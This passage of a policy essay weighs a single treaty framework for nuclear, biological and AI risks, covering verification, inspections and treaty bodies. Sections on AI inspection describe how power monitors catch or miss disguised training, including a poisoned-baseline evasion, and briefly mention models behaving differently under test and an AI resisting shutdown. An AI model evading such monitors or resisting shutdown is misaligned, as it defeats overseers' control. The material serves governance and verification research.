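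### Kohler's right to compel

Kohler paid more attention to states that refuse to act. He set out his plan in *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, published in The Regulatory Review in June 2020. A panel of experts, or representatives of the parties, would identify urgent existential risks by a qualified majority, a threshold higher than half. A risk would be urgent if the cost of reducing it was rising rapidly or it was about to become unmanageable.

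Each party would then have to counter the risk on its own territory, and ask other parties for help if it could not manage alone. If a party refused to act, the others could take "all necessary lawful forms of action" to compel it.

The strongest argument for such a rule is an outbreak of a deadly engineered virus. If one government fails to contain the virus, other countries may be unable to contain it either. Kohler pointed out that some governments refuse foreign help out of pride or concern for their sovereignty. Under Wilson's treaty, the experts could order the government that failed to contain the virus to act, but other states would have no special right to intervene.

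Kohler admitted that the duty to seek help and the right to compel conflict with the present international order, and that a new agreement cannot override an older one unless every party to the older one consents. If "lawful" means only what the law already allows, such as protests and some trade measures, the right to compel adds little. If Kohler meant it to include military force, the right would conflict with the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties and allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. He proposed that states add a sanction clause to their other agreements to get round part of this difficulty.

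The right to compel also gives some states a reason not to sign. It applies only to signatories, so a government that expected to become a target would be safer outside the treaty. The right would probably never work against a major power, because forcing a state with a large nuclear arsenal to do anything would risk the kind of catastrophe the other parties wanted to prevent.

Kohler's organisation, the Regulatory Institute, also drafted a Convention on Existential Risks and asked the public for comments. In its announcement, the Institute argued, as Wilson had, that a general convention would be ready for new dangers and would cover those that fall between existing treaties. It said that a gene-editing laboratory needs little space and could operate on a ship in the open ocean, under the flag of a country too weak to supervise it, so surveillance should extend to the oceans. Even a treaty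 that every state had joined would miss such a laboratory if it relied on each government to police its own territory.

The Institute also suggested that states might give up more sovereignty under a convention limited to threats to human existence than under an ordinary treaty. The Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan, less than a year after Hiroshima, is a reason to doubt this. The Institute said it could not itself lobby for the convention and invited others to start a campaign.

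### Proposals that include existing nuclear weapons

Wilson and Kohler each mention nuclear war as a possible global catastrophe, but neither proposes rules for existing warheads. Under Kohler's agreement, a panel could in theory declare those arsenals an urgent existential risk, and the nuclear-armed parties would then have to counter the risk from their own weapons. Any nuclear-armed government would therefore either demand an exemption or stay out.

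One proposed treaty would cover both existing arsenals and future inventions. In *We need an Earth System Treaty to save civilisation* (2023), the Australian science writer Julian Cribb described the plan, which comes from a group called the Council for the Human Future. The treaty would include a universal ban on nuclear weapons and a Global Technology Convention to oversee dangerous new sciences and technologies. AI would come under the convention, since *Australia, the UN and the future of humanity* (Pearls and Irritations) lists uncontrolled technology among the ten threats behind the plan and gives AI as an example.

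The same treaty would also deal with climate change, food supply, chemical pollution, population and disinformation, create a world currency, and adopt all 17 of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. *The Earth System Treaty* (Cribb, 2024) argues that states have to address the threats together because they are connected. The threats may be connected, but each added subject gives some government another reason not to sign. For example, a state that would accept limits on pathogen research might reject the currency or the population plan.

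Cribb also gave no details of how the technology convention would make decisions or check compliance. Individuals and companies could sign the treaty alongside governments. Their signatures might build public pressure but would not bind any state. The nuclear part would repeat the existing nuclear ban treaty, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

Researchers closer to government have asked for much less. The Global Priorities Project report, which Finland's foreign ministry funded, discusses nuclear war at length alongside engineered pandemics and AI. Its three recommendations, chosen from over 100 ideas with help from more than 50 researchers and policy-makers, are rules for research on solar geoengineering, international exercises for severe engineered pandemics, and more attention to existential risk at the UN. The last could include a General Assembly statement and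 a small UN office to coordinate the agencies that deal with each danger. None of the three is a general treaty or a cut in nuclear arsenals.

They also considered making it an international crime to recklessly expose humanity to extinction. This would have required amending the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. They decided against recommending it for now, partly because important states, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified the statute, so the new crime might not change the behaviour of those taking the greatest risks. They also acknowledged that their proposed UN office, if weak, might lead other agencies to assume that somebody else was handling the problem.

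Even a body that only studied new technologies could meet resistance. ETC Group, a campaign organisation, has called for an international mechanism to assess their effects on health, the environment and society. The mechanism would have no power to ban anything. ETC Group says the United States, Britain and Japan opposed a UN forum for this kind of scrutiny during UN development talks in 2015. The group is not neutral, but if its account is right, two Western nuclear powers objected to something far milder than Wilson's treaty.

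The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (2022) for the UN's Human Development Report. In a passage quoted by The Alternative Global's *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, he compared building such institutions to writing a constitution for humanity. The analogy suggests something more binding than coordination, but it is not a treaty text. The Alternative Global, which covers community movements, replied that trust has to grow from communities upwards and that people cannot expect political elites to supply it. Ord's more specific policy ideas mostly address each danger separately. For example, he has suggested raising the Biological Weapons Convention's budget from $1.4 million to $80 million and reviving the American-Russian treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

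Nobel laureates have made the most prominent recent appeals on nuclear weapons and AI together. At a 2025 meeting in Chicago on preventing nuclear war, laureates also called on states to hold more talks on the scientific, legal and military implications of AI (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). More than 200 people, including laureates and experts from leading AI companies, attended a second meeting at the Vatican in July 2026. The organisers wrote beforehand that people could no longer understand or govern the century's great challenges "in isolation".

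The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), treats nuclear weapons and AI mostly separately. The only new treaty the Assembly requests is one against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control and launch nuclear weapons. It asks for separate negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons, and for governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI possible through shared verification and evaluations. It also wants no organisation to begin fully automated self-improvement of AI systems without the means to monitor and halt it.

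A treaty on AI in nuclear launch systems would be much easier to negotiate than Wilson's, because it would cover one use of AI in a handful of countries. But it would have to define "reckless", because every nuclear-armed government could claim that its own use of AI was careful. These governments would also be reluctant to let inspectors examine the software that controls their missiles.

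## Can one set of rules fit nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI?

Wilson's and Kohler's panels would each judge every dangerous technology, but their decisions would have little effect unless someone could check that governments and companies obeyed them. Arms inspectors usually check compliance by counting something that is hard to make and hard to hide. Nuclear weapons depend on such a material, and the largest AI systems depend, for now, on scarce chips, but most pathogens depend on nothing similar. One framework could therefore ban the hostile use of all these technologies in the same words, but it would need different rules for inspecting them and preventing accidents.

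### What inspectors could count

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Listed chemicals and their ingredients | None for most pathogens | Advanced chips, usually thousands in a data centre |
| Visibility | High: plants are large and the material is radioactive | Medium: a weapons plant can look like a pesticide plant | Low: a small laboratory is enough | High for a large data centre, low for what its chips are doing |
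| Overlap of peaceful and harmful uses | Partial: few civilian uses need weapons-grade material | Large | Nearly complete | Nearly complete |
| Main owners | Governments | Companies | Universities, companies and governments | A few companies |
| Speed of change | Slow | Moderate | Fast | Very fast |
| Copying | Each bomb needs new material | Each batch needs new ingredients | A living sample multiplies | Anyone with the file can copy a model |

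The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA still assumes that a state needs about 8 kilograms for a first bomb, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A limit on these materials that made sense when the NPT took effect in 1970 therefore still makes sense.

A laboratory can grow as much virus as it needs from a single vial, so an inspector who accounted for 99.9% of a pathogen stock would have learned almost nothing. The closest thing to a scarce input is made-to-order DNA, so Wilson wanted governments to license the machines that make it. But universities and hospitals order this DNA every day, and someone who starts from a natural pathogen may not need any.

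In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) looked for an input to AI development that an inspector could account for. They chose high-end AI chips because they are specialised and bulky, whereas data and algorithms take up almost no physical space and electricity has many other uses.

Chips are still harder to control than plutonium. They are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders can't find them (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Computing power also has far more peaceful uses than fissile material or even DNA synthesis tools, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026).

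Counting chips also helps much less once a model exists. A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a company that publishes its weights cannot recall them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, notes that nuclear weapons have no direct parallel to this risk. The largest files do run to terabytes, which Ansari says may make a theft somewhat easier to notice.

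Numerical limits for AI go out of date quickly. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Ansari reports that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Meanwhile, better methods let developers get the same ability from less computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting the limit whenever a new model matches the test scores of earlier ones with less computation. That rule would be sensible, but a treaty would have to let somebody change the limit without a new round of ratifications.

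Private ownership need not be a major obstacle, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already obliges governments to make private chemical plants file declarations and admit inspectors. But AI companies are unusually powerful. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) notes that in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked. A government might struggle to check its own companies' declarations before passing them on.

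### How inspectors check nuclear material

The IAEA begins with a government's initial report on all the nuclear material in its country. Each plant then records what enters and leaves, and about once a year the operator measures everything on site. Inspectors compare the records with the stock using a simple sum:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that started with 1,000 kilograms of nuclear material, received 200 and shipped 150 should hold 1,050. If it holds 1,048, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Inspectors test the operator's figures by counting containers, weighing some of them, measuring their radiation and sending small samples to a laboratory.

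The sum is only as accurate as the measurements. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, or ten times what the IAEA thinks a first bomb requires. Inspectors therefore also rely on the seals, cameras and special inspections that *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes. They can also swab surfaces for traces of undeclared material.

Inspectors need to detect diverted nuclear material quickly because a state might turn it into a bomb within weeks. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. In July 2025 it told Iran that a check of its declared stock was overdue. To detect diversion, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

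All of this depends on each state's initial report. Some states with little nuclear material have an older kind of agreement that does not require one, and the IAEA says this significantly limits its ability to draw credible conclusions about them.

The NPT does not require the major powers to open their warhead stores to the IAEA, so the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's weapons under separate treaties. Under START I, each side could keep inspectors at certain sites around the clock to check every vehicle large enough to carry a missile or other restricted item (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring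 neutrons without opening the missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this case to show how nuclear verification relies on physical measurement.

### Chemicals and pathogens

The OPCW works from three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as sarin, that have almost no use except as weapons. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used in large amounts to make plastics. Each year, governments declare which plants make or use these chemicals above set quantities, and the rules are strictest for Schedule 1.

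Inspectors then visit a selection of plants. They compare the declaration with production records and check whether the pipes, reactors and safety equipment suit the declared product. If they take a sample, they do so with the plant's staff present and leave part of it behind so that the plant can dispute the result. They can test the sample on site with an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies each chemical by the mass of its fragments. If doubts remain, they send sealed portions to at least two approved laboratories elsewhere.

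Inspectors could not simply copy this procedure for biology. A positive test for anthrax bacteria may mean only that a laboratory is developing a vaccine or that infected cattle grazed nearby. A state could also destroy an illegal stock before a visit and regrow it afterwards. Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly because the United States wanted to protect companies' secrets, according to Wasil and colleagues. Inspectors could still examine a laboratory's size, staff, equipment and safety arrangements, but they would be judging whether its explanation of its work was plausible.

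### How inspectors might check AI

No treaty yet provides for inspections of AI. Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, the owners of large groups of AI chips would declare the chips and what they run on them. "Large" here means thousands of chips working for several months. Inspectors would then have four things to check:

1. Whether the declared work really produced the declared model. Inspectors could choose parts of the training records at random and run them again on a secure computer to see if the results match.

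2. Whether the model obeys the rules. They could test it for dangerous abilities, for example, or search its training data for banned biological sequences.

3. Whether the chips did anything else. The declared work should account for all the computing the chips could have done, much as a plant's records should account for its uranium.

4. Whether anyone has a data centre that nobody declared. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips themselves, because a hidden data centre is hard to find.

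A cheat has to defeat only one of these checks, so Baker and colleagues suggest six overlapping sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Governments could start using the human sources fairly soon. Engineers have yet to build much of the technical equipment or test it against a determined cheat.

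Two experiments in 2026, each on a single Nvidia H200 chip, tested whether power measurements can distinguish training, which creates or changes a model, from ordinary use of a finished one. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the chip's power cables and recorded its power use while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

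They then disguised the training in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed small updates to a model with long stretches of ordinary use, and the software caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. That rate rose to at least 98% after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

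In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the power pattern of permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so inspectors would not need to guess how someone might cheat. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

But the method fails if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the original recording. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of permitted work used to set the alarm level. The monitor then missed every instance of one kind of hidden training and gave inspectors no sign that anything was wrong. The IAEA's initial reports have a similar weakness, since a false starting point makes every later comparison unreliable.

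These are good results for a first attempt, but leading companies train models on many thousands of chips at once, and Kimpson's test model was tiny. Neither experiment shows that inspectors could monitor a whole data centre run by a hostile government.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed, but not built, a device that would take digital fingerprints of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random and ask the operator for the matching data, which a secure facility would check without showing it to them. If an operator has falsified a share *p* of the records, the chance of catching at least one after *k* random checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance. The device would not stop secret work inside the building, but it should make sending the results out by cable hard. Guards would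 still have to stop anyone from using a hidden transmitter.

Ansari rated 20 verification mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. Inspectors could already visit data centres and take rough power readings, but meters inside chips and mathematical proofs of how a company trained a model still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that the chip-based mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls for continuous on-site checks of chip use at declared facilities and would have its own technical body improve the methods.

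Cheats can also avoid large data centres. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers spread across continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. A company could also train a large model in secret and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the legal limit. Baker and colleagues accept that their scheme may miss small-scale uses of an advanced model, and that these could still be dangerous.

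Measuring the computation used to train a model also reveals little about what the model can do. An inspector can count centrifuges without knowing how to design a better one. But judging an AI system's abilities may require an inspector as capable as the system, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. Inspectors could probably learn to verify how much computation a company used to train a model, but it is much less clear that they could verify that the model is safe.

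### Banning a purpose instead of a list

The general purpose criterion bans any agent held for a forbidden purpose, so a treaty does not have to list every dangerous germ or chemical. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for prophylactic ...".

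The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same method. Article II counts all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

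The criterion is the best evidence that a treaty can cover inventions nobody has made yet. The type and quantity of a substance are evidence of its purpose, so applying the criterion doesn't depend on knowing what its owner is thinking. For example, a hospital might need a gram of a toxin but could not justify having a tonne.

The criterion bans the use of a new agent as a weapon from the start, but routine inspections have to wait until experts identify the agent, as the Novichok nerve agents show. When attackers used a Novichok in England in 2018, these agents were not on the OPCW's schedules, but using them as a weapon was already illegal. The strict rules on declaring and inspecting Schedule 1 chemicals applied to them only after the parties' 2019 decision to add them to that schedule took effect.

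A similar clause for AI could ban any system that someone builds or keeps for mass killing. It would often add little, because existing conventions already ban using AI to make a nerve agent or a biological weapon. It might fill a gap for attacks on power grids or hospital computers. But "types and quantities" would be weak evidence of purpose here, since a model that finds software flaws is equally useful for repairing and exploiting them.

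A ban based on purpose helps even less when nobody has a hostile purpose. In July 2026, models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's purpose was lawful, so a rule modelled on the biological convention would not have applied. Nor would such a rule cover a virus that escapes from a vaccine laboratory, or an AI system that pursues a goal its developers never intended and resists their attempts to stop it.

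To cover such cases, a treaty has to regulate how people do dangerous work, whatever their reasons. Wilson's test of "reasonable grounds for concern" could trigger such duties. A single sentence could require everyone to take precautions in proportion to the risk, but the precautions would have little in common. A virus laboratory needs filtered air, sealed rooms and a way to treat infected staff, while an AI company needs to test a model before release, limit what it can reach on a network and keep a reliable way to shut it down.

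Governments have found it useful to regulate hostile use and accidents separately, even within one technology. The NPT deals with nuclear weapons, while another convention, adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, requires states to warn each other about nuclear accidents. A single framework could contain both sets of rules, but it could not rely on the general purpose criterion for both.

### Four test cases

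The framework could define a dangerous technology as any object, organism, program or knowledge capable of causing a global catastrophe, using Rhodes and Kemp's threshold of a tenth of the world's population.

Read literally, this definition would exclude a nuclear warhead, which could destroy a city but could not kill 800 million people. The drafters could fix this by adding "alone or with others of its kind", which would clearly cover warheads. The disagreement would be about what the treaty should require. A duty to give up dangerous technologies would require the major powers to disarm, while a duty to keep them safe would require little more than these governments say they already do.

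Scientists may not know whether an engineered virus spreads between people, and they cannot ethically infect anyone to find out. Animal tests give only a partial answer and create their own risk. The treaty's definition would also have to cover the virus's genetic sequence, because a skilled laboratory can rebuild some viruses from a computer file. That would bring scientific papers and databases under the treaty.

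A frontier AI model, one of the most capable at a given time, is harder still to classify. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company still planned a broad release, but with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. A treaty would have to define the dangerous technology as the model, the model without its restrictions, or access to those abilities. It would also need its own threshold, because "critical" is a level on OpenAI's scale and does not mean that a tenth of humanity would die.

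The last case involves flaws in the mathematics behind cryptography rather than a weapon or a machine. In December 2026 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found long-standing weaknesses in the cryptography that protects online activity, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

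Inspectors could not count such a weakness, seal it in a container or destroy it, because it is a mathematical fact. The vulnerable cryptography has to be replaced, which the two companies plan to do in their own systems by the first half of 2027. A ban on possessing dangerous knowledge would also apply to the people making the repairs. It is also unclear whether a ban on research would help. The US National Security Agency reportedly asked the companies to suspend their cryptography research. They replied that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

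Even the right degree of secrecy varies from one security flaw to the next. In July 2026 Anthropic published an AI-assisted attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Publishing it was safe because the attack did not affect any system in use, and it gave others a reason not to adopt HAWK. But publishing an attack on cryptography that banks use today could be disastrous.

The weaknesses announced in December would probably fall outside the definition, because even a serious failure of online security might kill few people directly. Lowering the threshold to include them would also bring in many ordinary software flaws, which researchers find every day. A general definition could therefore justify asking experts for an assessment, but it is too vague to be the only basis for what a government must ban.

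### What the technologies could share

Warning is the easiest function to share across these technologies. Governments must already notify each other of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and report certain disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing them. A framework could extend this duty to an AI system that escapes its developer's control, or to a newly found flaw in widely used cryptography. In each case a government would report what happened, who is at risk and what others can do. Rules on who sees the report would have to differ, because doctors everywhere need a new virus's genetic sequence, while details of a cryptographic flaw should at first reach only the people who can repair it.

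Expert assessments of nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI could share a secretariat and a procedure, including deadlines and rules on conflicts of interest. Each field would need mostly different experts, but they would have to work together on some cases. For example, neither a virologist nor a computer scientist alone could judge the whole risk of an AI model that can help a beginner make a virus.

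Emergency consultation could work in much the same way for every technology. Under START I, American and Soviet officials met regularly in a joint commission, and either side could call a special session. Baker and colleagues suggest a sequence for handling unclear evidence about AI: ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site, demand more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, ask for a temporary shutdown. Governments could follow the same sequence if uranium went missing or a laboratory could not explain an outbreak nearby.

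Each technology would need its own inspections and numerical limits. There is no number of AI chips equivalent to 8 kilograms of plutonium, and for most viruses no amount is small enough to ignore. Even the rules for taking samples would have to differ. A chemical company loses little when an inspector takes a few drops of its product, but an inspector who copied an AI model's weights would have the entire product. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors run their tests on secure computers that release little more than whether the model passed.

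## Is one treaty organisation better than several?

Nuclear, biological and AI inspectors would need different skills and rules, but they could work for one organisation. That organisation could close gaps between treaties and help governments trade concessions on one technology for concessions on another. But if every member had a veto, a dispute about one technology could stop work on the rest.

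In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) considered the narrower question of whether one institution should oversee AI policy. Drawing on the history of trade, environmental, labour and arms agreements, they concluded that the answer depends on the institution's design, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than several separate ones. They chose their cases to illustrate what can happen, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often it does.

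### What one organisation could do better

Separate bodies can work against each other without meaning to. The 1987 Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. No environmental body had authority over both the ozone and climate treaties, and governments did not agree to phase down these gases until 2016. Similarly, a biosecurity agency might want companies to train AI on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses to help detect suspicious DNA orders, while an AI agency might want to ban those sequences from training data.

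A single body would also be cheaper to take part in. Hundreds of environmental agreements each have their own meetings and reports, and poorer states struggle to keep up. In AI, every new body would have to hire from the same small pool of experts.

Another benefit of a single organisation is that governments would have fewer chances to move a subject to whichever forum suits them best. When developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development conference to deal with intellectual property, richer states pushed the subject to a specialised UN agency and later to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where they got the rules they wanted. In 2019 the United States blocked a Canadian and French plan for an international AI panel at the G7, and the talks moved to the OECD. But weaker parties use this tactic too. Campaigners and sympathetic governments took the landmine ban out of the stalled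 talks on conventional weapons and finished it elsewhere, so there might have been no ban if only one forum had existed.

The last advantage of a single organisation is that governments can trade concessions on one technology for concessions on another. Suppose the United States would gain 5 points from limits on Russian missiles and lose 3 from opening its AI data centres to inspectors, while Russia would lose 3 from the missile limits and gain 5 from the inspections. Each government would reject the agreement that leaves it worse off, but if they signed both together, each would gain 2 points. Developing countries made a similar trade in the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations, from 1986 to 1994, when they accepted rules on intellectual property partly in return for better access to rich countries' markets for textiles and farm goods.

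Such bargains don't strictly need a common organisation. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences and, on the same day, a separate agreement limiting offensive missiles. But when agreements are linked, a government that thinks the other side is cheating on missiles may stop admitting AI inspectors in retaliation.

### What could go wrong

Large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The comparison is imperfect because the later round also covered services and intellectual property, but a single framework would add subjects in the same way. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If the computation used to train leading AI models kept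 doubling every six months, it would double 22 times in those eleven years.

Cihon and colleagues expect delays to be worst when a few states have much more at stake than others and when companies know more than governments. Both conditions apply to AI.

An organisation can also outlive the conditions it was designed for. The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, had great difficulty in the 1990s changing who takes part in its work and how it makes rules. A central body is also a convenient target for lobbyists. Critics accused the World Health Organization of giving companies too much influence over its response to the 2009 flu pandemic. Splitting the work among several bodies would not necessarily reduce lobbyists' influence, because rich companies and governments can afford to send people to every meeting.

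A treaty organisation that wants every major power as a member may have to ask little of them. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected the US Senate to reject a demanding treaty, so they settled for national pledges with few legal duties that the president could accept without Senate approval. The weaker terms applied to every party, and the United States later left anyway.

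A single central body also carries the risk of losing all the rules at once. Cihon and colleagues point out that a system of separate bodies would fail completely only if all of them broke down together. This is true, but less reassuring for catastrophic risks than for trade, because losing only the pathogen rules could still be disastrous. If one central body had a 10% chance of collapsing in a given decade, that would also be the chance of losing all the rules. Four separate bodies with the same odds, failing independently, would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of all collapsing, but a 34% chance of at least one collapsing.

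### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is a real example of the danger that one dispute blocks everything else. It has 65 members, including all nine nuclear-armed states. In a March 2022 decision, it described itself as the "single multilateral disarmament negotiating forum" (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament*, 2026). Its 2026 agenda includes nuclear disarmament, weapons in outer space, and radiological and other new weapons of mass destruction, the subject of the Soviet draft of 1975.

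The Conference works by consensus. Each year its members must agree on a programme of work, which sets out which subjects they will negotiate on and which they will only discuss. A government that objects to one line can therefore hold up the whole programme.

This procedure has worked before. The Conference completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. It also negotiated the nuclear test ban until 1996, when India blocked the final text and Australia took it to the General Assembly. The Conference has not produced a treaty since.

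The next treaty was meant to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs. Members agreed on a mandate for the talks in 1995. China then also wanted negotiations on weapons in outer space, which the United States refused, and many states without nuclear weapons wanted talks on nuclear disarmament. Each side withheld agreement on the subject others cared about to get movement on its own. Linking the subjects gave every government another reason to wait instead of producing the intended bargain.

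In May 2009 the members finally adopted a programme that allowed negotiations on fissile material and discussions on the other main subjects. Pakistan then blocked the decisions needed to begin work, because a halt to production would have left India with a larger stock than its own. A compromise draft in 2013 restored a reference to the 1995 mandate, but it lacked consensus and the Conference's president did not put it forward for adoption, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CD fails again*.

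Governments have considered leaving. In 2011 China's ambassador said that moving the fissile material talks elsewhere might not be hard, but that a replacement would struggle to have the same effect, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Concluding plenary of the Chinese presidency*. Global Issues' *Deadlock over disarmament ‘not acceptable’* (2024) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, complaining of "no meaningful disarmament, year after year".

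Pakistan held the Conference's presidency in August 2026 and defended the institution. Its representative said the bus is not to blame when passengers cannot agree on a destination, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026). This defence has some merit, since the same body finished the chemical weapons treaty under the same consensus rule. But the yearly programme allows a dispute over one subject to hold up others. Pakistan's objection concerned fissile material, yet it also held up formal work on outer space and radiological weapons. If each subject had its own forum, Pakistan could have stayed out of the fissile material talks without stopping the others.

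### Russia inside the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a test of the same rule on technology that changes much faster. Its 42 members keep a common list of conventional arms and dual-use goods, from lasers to computer chips, whose export governments should control. Members make political commitments rather than treaty obligations, and each carries them out through its own export laws, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The arrangement replaced COCOM, the group through which Western governments kept technology from the Soviet bloc, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and Russia has been a member from the start.

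Adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's export control list requires every member's agreement. According to SIPRI, Russia has used this rule since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 to veto new items at Wassenaar and in the groups that control missile and nuclear exports. Wassenaar members negotiate in private, so outsiders don't have a complete list of what Russia blocked. The best clue is what other members later controlled without Russia, chiefly quantum computers, advanced chips and the machines that make such chips.

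They could do this because export controls are national laws. France acted in February 2024, and Britain and Canada followed by June, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. In September the United States imposed export controls on 24 technologies and waived its licence requirement for countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries initially qualified for the waiver for at least some of the technologies.

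Russia had vetoed several additions that other Wassenaar members wanted. This created a legal problem for the European Union, because the European Commission may change the EU's export control list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted under treaties or groups like Wassenaar. Meanwhile, a company could move a machine from an EU country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there.

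The member states solved this in May 2025 by making their own commitments outside Wassenaar's consensus decisions. That autumn, the Commission added quantum computers to the EU list, along with chips that score at least 6,000 on a measure of peak computing power. A second group of EU-only controls took effect on 20 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). These cover some data-centre chips that score as low as 1,600, as well as equipment used to print the finest circuits.

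Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and CSIS notes that Russia would have to vote for its own removal. Russia also obstructs new applicants such as Montenegro, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The other members have not abandoned Wassenaar, partly because many countries' laws rely on its list, including those of non-members such as Singapore and Taiwan. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Wassenaar still makes small updates, while members adopt the disputed controls outside it.

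The November 2026 update also includes a change by the Australia Group, which controls chemical and biological exports and does not include Russia. The group tightened its rule on machines that make DNA, which now covers those that can produce chains longer than 500 units, down from 1,500. If one organisation had handled all these exports by consensus, Russia could have blocked that change as well, though nobody knows whether it would have. The disadvantage of leaving Russia out is that the Australia Group's rules do not commit Russia to anything.

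A veto would be harder to work around in a single framework than in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Exporting countries can agree among themselves to stop selling a chip, but inspecting a Russian laboratory requires Russia's consent. Majority voting would remove the veto, but the major powers might then refuse to join, as with Wilson's treaty.

### A common frame with separate protocols

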